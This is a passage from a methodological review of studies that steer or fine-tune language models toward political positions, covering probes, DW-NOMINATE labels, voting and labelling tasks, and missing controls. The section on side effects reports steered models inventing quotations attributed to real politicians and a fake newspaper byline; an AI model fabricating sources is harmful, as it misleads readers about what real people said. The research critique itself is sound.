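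Text without names is a better test of the probes. Kim and colleagues ran them over unsteered essays one token at a time, and the scores for the highlighted passages look sensible. A passage on a woman's right to decide about her own body scores as liberal, and one describing abortion as the ending of a human life scores as conservative. But these are selected examples, and the team left a systematic evaluation to later work. Across 90 essays per model, the mean score was slightly to the right of zero for all three models, whereas GPT-4o rated their unsteered statements as liberal on average in the steering test. The prompts differed, so both results could be right, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the probe's zero as the political centre.

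### What the steering test measured

To steer a model, Kim and colleagues replace a head's activation x with

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is that head's probe weights, σ is the standard deviation of its activations, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes right and a negative one pushes left. They do this at the K heads that best predict DW-NOMINATE, for every token the model generates. The probe can't be used to judge the result, since θ·x′ = θ·x + ασ|θ|², which rises with α whatever the model writes.

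The team therefore had GPT-4o rate the slant of the models' text on a seven-point scale. They asked for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and trust in science, and began each answer with "I believe that". They generated one essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, seven values of α from −30 to 30, and six values of K, for a total of 1,134 essays.

The correlation between α and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These figures cover only the 189 essays per model written with 64, 80 or 96 steered heads. Steering fewer heads had less effect, so the figures describe the method at its stronger settings. The correlation was strongest for immigration and abortion, and weaker but still positive for trust in science and free speech.

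A correlation measures how consistently the slant followed α, not how far it moved, so small, dependable shifts could produce a higher correlation than large, erratic ones. The models are also hard to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 is more sensitive to the intervention, but their formula doesn't rescale θ to a common length, so the same α may have been a larger intervention in Llama 2.

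Ten human raters scored only 21 of the essays that GPT-4o rated. All 21 were by Llama 2, so nobody checked the ratings for Mistral or Vicuna. With so few essays, the intraclass correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value from about 0.79 to 0.96. The prompt also asked GPT-4o to rate "the political ideology of the writer", so its ratings may reflect tone as well as position.

Strong steering makes the text less coherent. At α = ±40 and ±50, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the responses coherent in all three models, which is why the main test stops at ±30. Responses within that range can also contradict themselves. One Llama 2 response at α = 20 states that people should be able to marry regardless of sex, then that marriage should be defined as between a man and a woman. A rater can reasonably call this response conservative, but it would be hard to predict a vote on a marriage bill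 from it.

Liberal-steered essays were also much longer on some issues, particularly gun control and climate change. Kim and colleagues wonder whether this reflects a real difference in how liberals and conservatives argue. The difference in length could also be a side effect of the intervention, and it gives the rater a cue unrelated to policy. Rating only the first hundred words of each essay would be a simple way to check whether length affects the ratings.

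The steering test had no placebo direction. A vector trained on the shuffled scores would have been a good one, since it could be added to the same heads at the same strength but would carry no political information. An experiment on Llama 2 partly makes up for this. Steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between α and slant, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022. So the slant doesn't shift just because a disturbance is added somewhere in the model.

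The same experiment shows that a high probe correlation doesn't identify a good place to steer. Some of the later heads predict DW-NOMINATE very well. One in layer 26 of Llama 2 reached a correlation of 0.84, within 0.02 of the best head in the model. But steering the later heads had no measurable effect on the slant. One likely reason is that a late change has few layers left in which to influence the output.

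Kim and colleagues also tested steering on two events that Llama 2 can't have memorised because they happened after its training data ended, the ADVANCE Act on nuclear energy and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. They gave the model neutral summaries of both. Across 21 essays on each event, α and rated slant correlated at 0.479 for the ADVANCE Act and 0.470 for the strike. The vector can therefore change how the model writes about a new event, although unions and nuclear power were familiar subjects.

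In the published examples on the ADVANCE Act, both steered responses support the law. The leftward one stresses climate change and marginalised communities, and the rightward one stresses energy security and dependence on Russia and China. Kim and colleagues consider this a success because the act had bipartisan support and the responses give each side's reasons for it. However, steering changed only the slant of the responses, and both would correspond to the same vote on a roll call.

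The study's main gap is that the team used DW-NOMINATE scores as training labels but never placed the steered output on that scale. As a result, nobody can say whether α = 20 moves Llama 2 to Susan Collins's position or well past Rand Paul's. To find out, researchers could have each steered version vote on bills from the 116th Congress and estimate its position from those votes, with the bills' parameters held fixed.

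### A party direction learned from tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam explicitly uses party as the label. The training data are 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B named the correct party for only 64.4% of them, but a probe on its layer 18 activations reached an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so guessing would give 0.5.

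Tam also tried a simple direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. That is possible, but correlated noise could produce the same gap. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for Republicans or −1 for Democrats, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 that reflects how formal the tweet is. The second is the same noise alone. The party averages differ only in the first number, so the simple direction uses only that number and has an AUC of about 0.71. A probe can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which removes the noise and separates the parties perfectly.

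If used as a steering vector, however, the probe's direction would also push the second number down and change how formal the text is, so the direction that classifies better could steer worse. This is a reason to test both kinds of vector. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* steers with differences in averages instead of probe weights.

Tam defends the choice of tweets by arguing that a vote score carries no information about how partisans talk, and language models produce text. That seems right if the goal is to make text sound Republican, but it is a weaker basis for claims about ideology. Tam acknowledges that the direction may not match other notions of political leaning. For example, one of the strongest Republican features in the activations responds to attacks on the Biden administration. In 2018, attacks on the president would mostly have come from Democrats,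 so part of the direction may depend on who was in office.

The probe may also recognise individual politicians. Each member contributed many tweets on average, and Tam doesn't describe keeping all of a member's tweets in the same cross-validation fold. If some were in the training set and others in the test set, the probe could predict a member's party from their habitual phrases or home state. Testing the probe on members excluded from training would show whether this affected the results.

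Tam steers at layer 18 because party is easy to predict there and 14 layers remain to act on the change. The added vector is 15–30% as long as the activation. Tam reports that steering systematically changed the output across 150 prompts, sometimes reversing the position, changing the register or producing invented quotations. But the paper doesn't report how often each happened, and no one rated the outputs blind. In Tam's companion paper, amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa. Steering could therefore have a real average effect but still be unreliable for any one prompt.

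Removing a direction answers a different question from adding it. If a push changes the output, the direction can influence what the model writes. If the slant disappears when the direction is gone, the model was relying on it. To remove a direction ω of length 1 from an activation h, software computes

h′ = h − (h·ω)ω

With the party direction removed, the model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biography. But it still said Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis, so some slant remained toward both left and right. Tam suggests that the slant may be spread through the model's weights, occupy other directions, or re-emerge in later layers. The published examples don't include the unmodified model's completions, which makes it hard to see what the removal changed.

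### What instruction tuning leaves in place

The companion paper, *The Neutral Mask*, examines what happened to this direction during the training that turned Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model. Tam ran 84 prompts through the base and chat models and measured both on the party axis. Scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat model. The direction was still present in the chat model, but the prompts varied much less along it. However, Tam built the axis from the chat model's activations and cautions that the base model's scores may not have the same political meaning. A probe trained on the base model would make the comparison fairer.

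Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring directions, called features. Five features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy for voting rights. Some were active in the base model on these prompts, but in the chat model all five were zero on every prompt. Tam had found these features in the first paper by seeing which partisan tweets they responded to, so the chat model can still activate them.

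When Tam steered the two models with such features, only the base model's text changed political sides. With the anti-Biden feature added, for example, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the chat model still described their official aims. Tam concludes that tuning removes the causal link between partisan directions and the text a model produces.

That is hard to reconcile with the first paper, in which pushing the same chat model along the whole party direction reversed some of its positions. The choice of direction may explain the difference. For a push of the same length, the full direction moves the activation about eight times as far along the party axis as the anti-Biden feature does. The format may matter too. In the first paper the chat model continues the user's sentence, while in the second it answers like an assistant, often with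 an introduction and a list. Tam may have prompted the model differently. A model that is continuing a sentence may be less likely to give both sides.

Together, the two papers suggest that tuning weakened the link but did not eliminate it. To measure how much it weakened, researchers would need to steer both models along both kinds of direction, with the same prompt format and matched steering strengths, and have the resulting text rated blind.

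## Whether a steered slant carries over to other political tasks

If steering makes a model more conservative, its simulated votes should shift to the right along with its essays, and perhaps its judgments of other people's statements should too. Its arithmetic should stay as good as before. In the few studies that have looked beyond essays, the effect varied by task and by model, and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended.

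### Labelling, voting and rewriting

Zhang (2025) built steering vectors from DW-NOMINATE scores using Kim and colleagues' method, then tested them on three tasks in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The labelling task used 240 one-sentence statements that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the voice of House members, 40 on each of six topics such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The steered model labelled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang tried seven steering strengths, from α = −30 (left) to α = 30 (right), averaged the labels at each strength, and correlated the averages with α.

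| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative figure means that steering the model left made it call more statements conservative. (Zhang reports coding liberal as +2 and conservative as −2, which would make the figure positive, so the actual coding was presumably the reverse. The models differ either way.) With 32 heads steered, Llama 2 called most statements conservative at α = −30 and the great majority liberal at α = 30. Zhang compares this to a change in viewpoint, since more of the political spectrum lies to the right of someone who has moved left.

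Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when steered left. Zhang suggests that this model doesn't distinguish its own position from the bias it detects. Alternatively, steering left may simply make the word "liberal" more likely, whatever the statement. Replacing the two labels with arbitrary letters, and swapping the letters at random, would help separate these explanations.

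With only seven points, a correlation weaker than about 0.75 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Five of the 15 correlations are weaker than that, including the two whose sign differs from the rest of their row, so those two reversals may be noise. The correlations also don't measure the size of the shift, because an average label that rose by only 0.01 at every step would still give a correlation of 1.00.

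In the voting task, the models responded to 40 prompts by choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as a liberal or as a conservative. Zhang left out α = ±30 here because it often made the text incoherent. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden almost every time at every steering strength tested. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 3.1 to the right produced more votes for Trump, as expected, but steering Llama 2 to the right produced more votes for Biden.

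Qwen's votes barely moved, according to the 2025 paper. In the 2026 thesis, however, Zhang describes a weak rightward shift in both Qwen and Llama 3.1 that varied with the number of heads. Even the expected result in Llama 3.1 is therefore not strong evidence that the vector carries over to voting.

For the rewriting task, Llama 2 had to make the 240 statements politically neutral, and GPT-5 rated the results. Steering shifted the rewrites in the intended direction, both left and right. In one statement about transgender students' privacy, steering left added a reference to "systemic oppression", while steering right made the text trail off into incoherence. Rewriting is close to the essay writing on which Kim and colleagues had already tested such vectors, so success here is weaker evidence of transfer than success at voting would have been.

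The thesis also applies the method to images. Zhang steered Janus-Pro, a model that generates text and images, as it drew "A politician". Leftward steering produced softer facial expressions, and rightward steering produced a stiffer posture. With the prompt "Hillary Clinton", strong steering put her in a high-collared Zhongshan suit when steered left and a black leather jacket when steered right. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the steering direction carries stereotypes about appearance as well as policy positions.

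### Why the votes did not follow

Zhang's main explanation for the voting results is that a model represents politics along several partly separate directions, so a vote may depend on things that the DW-NOMINATE direction misses, such as how the model represents each candidate. That could explain a weak effect, but Zhang didn't look for a separate voting direction. Researchers could train a second probe on the model's predicted votes and steer with that. The case for separate directions would be much stronger if the new vector changed the votes but not the labels and the DW-NOMINATE vector did the reverse.

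Zhang also suggests that chat training makes models resist steering. This training rewards friendly, cooperative answers, which may sound more like the centre-left than strong conservatism, so a push to the right might trigger a correction towards Biden. Tam found that some partisan features changed the side taken by a base model but not by its chat version, which fits this explanation. But all three of Zhang's models had chat training, and only Llama 2 clearly moved the wrong way. Repeating the test on the base versions would show how much the training matters.

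The design of the task is enough to explain why steering did not change the liberal persona's answer. The prompt asks how a liberal would vote, and "Biden" is the right answer whatever the politics of the person answering. The lack of change is therefore hardly evidence against the vector.

The task could also miss a real effect of steering. If steering lowered the probability of "Biden" from 99% to 80%, most answers would stay the same, even though the log-odds would fall from 4.6 to 1.4. Reporting the log-odds and dropping the persona would make the test fairer.

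Llama 2's conservative persona is harder to explain. Steering the model to the right made it label more statements liberal and vote Democratic more often. The labels fit a change of viewpoint, since a more conservative model should call more statements liberal, but the votes don't, since it should also vote for Trump more often. Steering Llama 3.1 to the right mostly had the reverse effect in both tasks. Zhang notes this parallel between the tasks, which makes the change-of-viewpoint explanation for Llama 2's labels less convincing, because the vector may just affect the model's short answers in the opposite way from its essays.

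### Refusals and "ideological depth"

Steering can also make a model stop answering. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, in *Beyond the Surface*. They used 1,000 two-choice questions designed to detect liberal views, 874 to build the steering vectors and 126 to test them. When they steered one layer at a time, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%.

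Stronger steering to the right made Gemma give more conservative answers, with almost no refusals. Llama also gave fewer liberal answers, but mainly because it refused more often. Reporting only the drop in liberal answers would make the steering look successful in both models.

Kabir and colleagues call the difference "ideological depth", meaning how rich a model's internal representation of politics is and how well it can take either side without refusing. As evidence, they used sparse autoencoders to count the features active on each test statement, and found on average 7.3 times as many in Gemma as in Llama. They conclude that Llama refuses because it lacks the political concepts it needs, not out of principle.

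The count doesn't support that conclusion well. It includes every feature active on a political statement, even those unrelated to politics. Gemma might show the same surplus on recipes, which would be easy to check. The two autoencoders also come from different projects, and the one for Llama was built for the base model, not the chat model. The abstract links richer political features to the model that is harder to steer, but in the experiments, Gemma had the richer features and was easier to steer. The abstract also describes removing a core political feature from each model, but the paper gives no results for this.

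Other evidence suggests that Llama 3.1 has the relevant concepts. When Tam steered the same chat model to the right, it produced a conservative argument against Medicare for All. Its refusals in Kabir and colleagues' test were also concentrated on socially contested topics, where we expect safety training to make a model cautious. Safety training therefore seems a more likely cause of the refusals than a lack of capability. Researchers could test this by comparing the probabilities of the two permitted answers and ignoring the option to refuse. If the conservative answer becomes more probable relative to the liberal one as steering gets stronger, the model can represent the conservative side even when it refuses to take it.

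Kabir and colleagues also estimated ideal points for steered models, which is rare in this field. They fitted a two-dimensional version of the IRT model to the answers, and Gemma's left-steered and right-steered versions ended up further apart than Llama's. As in Wachter and colleagues' study, however, all the respondents were language models, so the positions can't be compared with a legislator's or a voter's. The method also skips refusals, so Llama's position is based only on the questions it answered.

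### A racial vector that changed votes

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) shows how a steering vector can change predicted votes without being about ideology. The team used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate an electorate by predicting how respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had voted in 2020. Each prompt gave the respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The predictions were too Democratic or too Republican for some racial groups, and the team tested whether steering could make them more accurate.

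They built a vector from the difference between the model's activations for 100 white respondents and for 100 who were Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander. They then tested the vector at several strengths on 200 voters, 58% of whom had actually voted Democratic.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Democratic share | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

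At strength 4, the vector for race produced a Democratic vote for almost everyone, which must include many people whose profiles described them as conservative. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because a vector for race should change how the model takes race into account and leave the overall balance between the parties roughly unchanged.

The problem already appeared at strength 1, which the team used for all 5,141 respondents. Steering changed 367 predicted votes, 315 towards Biden and 52 towards Trump. The predicted Democratic share rose in every group, and the error in the overall share grew from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points. The largest error for any racial group, which the vector was supposed to reduce, rose from 16.9 to 18.2 points. The share of individual votes predicted correctly fell by only 0.6 points, so a researcher checking only individual accuracy would have missed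 the shift.

The way the team built the vector may explain the result. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model names a candidate. If the model predicts Democratic votes more often for non-white respondents, the difference in activations between the groups partly reflects whether the model is about to write "Biden" or "Trump". Comparing white and non-white respondents with the same predicted vote would remove most of this effect.

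Vectors built from political labels have the same weakness in reverse, so a rise in simulated Republican votes could come from a vector that has picked up religion, race or region. (Leakage between economic and social positions is a related problem within politics itself.)

### Side effects on the text

Steering can make a model invent evidence. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam found no source for quotations that the model had attributed to real people. At the lowest strength tested, steering the model rightward on Medicare for All produced a statement attributed to Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, with a made-up estimate of the tax increase. Steering it leftward produced statements attributed to Anthony Fauci and other public health experts. The model usually chose people whose politics matched the direction of steering, which makes the inventions more believable.

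Removing the party direction also led the model to invent a newspaper byline with a date and time. The model may therefore invent sources whenever it completes a fragment of political text, and steering may mostly determine which ones. Counting invented quotations in the unsteered model's completions would settle this. Invented sources also make slant harder to measure, since a rater may respond to the name of the person quoted.

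Steering can also change text in less obvious ways. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with vectors for 11 behaviours, including wealth-seeking, conscientiousness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, though none was a general left-right vector. A language model scored the text on 15 qualities before and after steering. The change was significant in 424 of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and quality. Steered text was more ambiguous in 94% of the tests of ambiguity and more contradictory in 91% of the tests of contradiction. Steering also reduced formality and the use of evidence more often than it increased them.

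The scoring is only moderately reliable. Cohen's kappa with a single human annotator averaged 0.48 for the 12 more common qualities. But the increases in ambiguity and contradiction were large and appeared in all three models. Because such different vectors had similar effects, the cause may be the disturbance itself rather than the behaviour the vector represents.

These changes matter for political scales because coders will struggle to place a text that contradicts itself. Tam's partisan probe also responded to formal phrasing, so a loss of formality alone could change a slant score. Perplexity, a common fluency check that measures how predictable a text is, correlated only weakly or moderately with the 15 qualities, so it can miss these changes. Adarsh and colleagues repaired the damage in about 78% of the cases they tried by adding a second vector for the affected quality, and the intended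 behaviour survived in about 93%.

### The controls a test needs

Five controls would rule out most of these alternative explanations.

| Control | What it rules out | Use in the three studies of political tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Any disturbance that large has the same effect | None |
| Vector for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the same effect | None |
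| Plain prompt | The task can't register a political shift | Kabir and colleagues; Qi and colleagues, with prompts about race; Zhang, only through the voting personas |
| Range of strengths | The result depends on one lucky setting | All three, though Qi and colleagues only in the trial on 200 voters |
| Test of general ability | The model is damaged, not more partisan | None, though Qi and colleagues tracked accuracy at predicting votes |

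A random direction is the easiest control to run and to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A random push therefore typically moves the activation along the party direction by less than 2% of the push's length, and usually has little political effect. Beating it shows only that the vector does more than add noise. A single random direction could also be unrepresentative, so researchers should use many. With 99 random directions, a vector that was no better than random would have the largest effect only 1% of the time.

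A vector for an unrelated concept is a harder test, because it changes the text in a meaningful way. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed an experiment of this kind, which asks whether vectors for emotions change a model's answers to a German voter-advice questionnaire. If a vector for anger moved the answers as far right as a vector for conservatism did, the second result would need another explanation. (In fine-tuning studies, training on neutral text serves a similar purpose.)

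A plain prompt such as "answer as a conservative" shows how far the model can move on a given task. If the prompt changes the model's votes and the steering vector doesn't, the problem lies with the vector. If neither changes them, the problem is probably with the task.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompts are also hard to beat. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards three undesirable traits, such as sycophancy, and compared the methods at the same level of coherence. A standard single-layer vector scored 30.2 for trait strength, while a prompt scored 95.7. Their own method, which steers at every layer and varies the strength by token, scored 96.4. Political studies should also match coherence, since a vector can look stronger than a prompt just because the researcher tolerated more broken text.

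Testing several steering strengths shows whether the effect grows steadily. Qi and colleagues' vector added 7 or 8 points to the Democratic share for each unit of strength up to 2, then 26 points between 2 and 4. At strength 4, the model gave the same answer for nearly every voter, so testing only that strength would have shown a misleadingly large effect.

The test of general ability should include non-political tasks in the same format as the political one. For Zhang's labelling task, the steered model could also label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. If steering it to the right changed those labels too, the vector would be affecting how the model answers two-choice questions, and the shift in its political labels might have nothing to do with ideology.

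## Fine-tuning a model towards a political position

Fine-tuning on political text gives a model a lasting slant, which makes it easy to test on many tasks. But training also changes other things about the model, including how often it agrees to answer political questions, and those changes can affect its test scores.

### Supervised and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning starts from prompts paired with the answers researchers want. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

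−Σ log P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

The training loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and it gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to each next token. A model trained on conservative answers therefore learns their vocabulary, length and format as well as their positions.

Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so most of the studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using thin matrices of rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

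In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to create RightWingGPT, with computing costs of less than $300. The training data included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political quizzes and 224 longer answers. RightWingGPT then gave right-leaning answers on other quizzes. Testing it on different quizzes was sensible, but online political quizzes cover many of the same issues, so the model had probably learned answers to very similar questions.

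A year later, Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). LeftWingGPT learned from about 34,000 snippets of text from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, left-leaning authors, and answers generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. RightWingGPT learned from about 32,000 snippets of the same kinds from the right, and DepolarizingGPT from about 14,000 meant to integrate both sides. On the quizzes, each version moved towards its intended region.

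Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, added preference training. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, selected the posts that expressed the intended ideology, wrote a question to fit each one, and then wrote two opposing answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by reducing

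−log σ(β[log(P(y<sup>+</sup>)/P<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>+</sup>)) − log(P(y<sup>−</sup>)/P<sub>0</sub>(y<sup>−</sup>))])

Here y<sup>+</sup> is the preferred answer and y<sup>−</sup> the rejected one. P is the probability the model gives an answer during training, and P<sub>0</sub> is the probability it gave before training. σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The formula rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

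Opening words that the two answers share cancel out. In one pair for the right-leaning model, both answers begin by saying that President Biden's policies have had "a multitude of" consequences, and they first differ at the words "devastating" and "positive". Training on this pair therefore starts with the choice between those two words, which differ more in slant than in policy.

Agiza and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the Political Compass and had GPT-4 rate their answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right). Both measures moved in the intended direction. However, the GPT-4 ratings rest on four distinct prompts, about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. None is about a policy, and a quiz and a reader can classify the same policy answer differently. In one published answer, a preference-trained model strongly agreed that controlling inflation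 is more important than controlling unemployment, which a quiz counts as right-wing and is usually a right-wing position. But it justified this by pointing to stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy, so a reader could call the answer left-leaning.

In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) compared fine-tuned models with the stated positions of real parties. They trained copies of Llama 2 13B Chat on speeches by five groups in the European Parliament, treating each speech as the answer to a question about the debate's topic. They then gave the models the 22 statements from EUANDI, a voting guide for the 2019 European election whose makers had published each national party's position.

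The option a model picked often contradicted its own explanation, so Chalkidis and Brandl also coded the explanations by hand. For the Greens and the far-right Identity and Democracy group, the chosen options, the explanations and the parties' positions agreed closely. For the left-wing GUE/NGL, only the explanations matched the parties' positions. The model for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) did worst, although the EPP had supplied the most speeches.

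Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that broad parties are harder to imitate because their members disagree. In a small check that supports this, they tried to infer German parties' positions from the parties' own written justifications and were right 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the CDU, an EPP member.

### Five positions and four training tasks

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to train models on finer political distinctions, dividing the American spectrum into Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. The definitions depend partly on willingness to compromise. For example, banning fossil fuels immediately is Progressive-Left, while moving to renewable energy over a decade is Left-Wing.

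They fine-tuned three small models, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on four tasks.

| Task | Training material |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | About 21,800 politicians' statements from the website OnTheIssues, which GPT-4o rewrote as first-person opinions with matching questions |
| Completing manifestos | Sentences with phrases removed, from the Democratic and Republican manifestos, plus centrist sentences by GPT-4o |
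| Ranking statements | Sets of five statements, one from each position, in order of agreement |
| Reading bills | 3,264 bills in Congress, with official labels for policy area and subject |

The first stage of training used every task except ranking to produce left, right and centre versions of each model. The second stage used questions and rankings to split the left and right versions into two positions each.

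To build the ranking sets, Paschalides and colleagues had a language model estimate how strongly each pair of statements contradict each other. They then searched for sets with a high value of

Σ c(q<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>j</sub>)w<sub>ij</sub>

where c is the contradiction between two statements. The weight w is −1 for neighbouring positions and otherwise equals the distance between them. This favours sets in which neighbours agree and the extremes clash. Real politicians are less orderly, as the left-wing Democrats who joined Republicans against the border funding bill showed, so a model that learns these rankings may become more consistent than the politicians it imitates.

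### Ideology scores from co-sponsorship

To sort the statements, Paschalides and colleagues needed a position for each of 447 politicians. They used the method behind the ideology score on GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The score depends on which of their colleagues' bills members co-sponsor, meaning publicly sign on to, and not on how they vote. The calculation starts from a table that counts how often each member (row) co-sponsored bills by each other member (column), with the number of bills that members introduced themselves on the diagonal. Here is an invented Congress of five:

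| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dee | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks such a table into a sum of simpler patterns, starting with the one that accounts for most of the numbers. This table needs only two patterns. The first gives all members the same value because they are equally active, and the second gives them the values v = −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Every entry equals 3 + 2v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, which is 5 for two members on the same side and 1 for opponents.

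In real data, the first pattern generally reflects how active members are, and the second usually separates left from right. The ideology score is the second pattern, rescaled to run from 0 (left) to 1 (right), so the five members score 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Paschalides and colleagues divided the real scores into five groups by clustering. Kamala Harris, at 0.07, is in the Progressive-Left group.

### Where the quizzes and the bills disagree

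Paschalides and colleagues first compared how the different versions ranked sets of statements left out of training. When the prompt also named each version's ideology, the rankings from Mistral's Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right versions differed strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.61. The results for neighbouring positions are less clear. According to the main text, Llama 3's two left-wing versions became harder to tell apart, but in the appendix their correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.51.

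On the quizzes, fine-tuning separated the main camps much more than prompting did. When the original models received a prompt naming the ideology, Progressive-Left and Center were 2.4 points apart on the Political Compass's economic axis. After fine-tuning, they were 7.4 points apart without such a prompt. Neighbouring positions remained hard to distinguish. The two left-wing positions differed by about 1 point and the two right-wing ones by about 1.9, but neither difference was statistically significant.

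In the final test, each version decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 real bills, and Paschalides and colleagues calculated an ideology score from its choices. The table lists the scores for Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3, in that order.

| Position | Average member of Congress | Original models with a prompt | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | 0.11 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.26 |
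| Left-Wing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.28 |
| Center | 0.45 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Right-Wing | 0.69 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.63 |
| Conservative-Right | 0.82 (implied by the z-scores) | 0.87, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.79, 0.79 |

On bills, the gap between Progressive-Left and Center was 9% to 27% smaller in the fine-tuned models than in the prompted ones, even though fine-tuning had tripled the gap on the quiz. One likely reason is that the training data was mostly short opinions in reply to questions, which resemble quiz answers much more than decisions about bills.

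The fine-tuned models match centrist members well, but all three are too moderate as Progressive-Left members. Mistral and Llama 3 come close to the Conservative-Right average, and Phi-2 is slightly too far right. Llama 3's scores of 0.26 for the Progressive-Left position and 0.63 for the Right-Wing position are more moderate than the members' averages, although Paschalides and colleagues write that the model overestimates how extreme these positions are. Its scores for the two left-wing positions are only 0.01 apart, compared with 0.13 in Congress.

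Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning consistently outperformed prompting on this test, but this conclusion depends on how a match is defined. They define a good match as a score within one standard deviation of the members' average. By that rule, the prompted and fine-tuned models each match in 7 of 15 cases. They seem to have used a looser rule to mark matches in their results table, which gives 8 for the prompted models and 13 for the fine-tuned ones.

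The members' averages are also uncertain. The published z-scores imply an average of about 0.16 for the Progressive-Left, but the appendix gives 0.11. With the appendix's averages and standard deviations for the first four positions, the prompted models would match in 11 of 12 cases and the fine-tuned models in 6. With only one score per model and position, these counts can't show which method is better, but they don't support the claim that fine-tuning clearly is.

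### How independent is the benchmark?

The match at the centre is the least informative result. In the invented Congress, Cal scores 0.5 by signing everyone's bills equally often, but a model that signed bills at random would also score near the middle. The prompts also named the sponsor's party, so a model could get a left-wing score by signing Democrats' bills regardless of their content. Removing the party name would show whether the models respond to the policies.

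It is also unclear how the models got their scores. The calculation Paschalides and colleagues describe scores members as sponsors of bills. A language model introduces no bills, so its column in the table would be empty and it would get zero on every pattern. They must have adapted the method, but they don't explain how.

The benchmark comes from the same score that was used to sort the training data. The test is only partly circular, because the models learned from politicians' statements and were tested on bills. A good match would show that what politicians say helps predict what they sign. But the test can't detect errors in the score. If the score places a member too far left, the Progressive-Left model learns from that member's statements and is then marked correct for behaving like that member. Paschalides and colleagues' check of their five groups against GovTrack's own labels has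 the same weakness.

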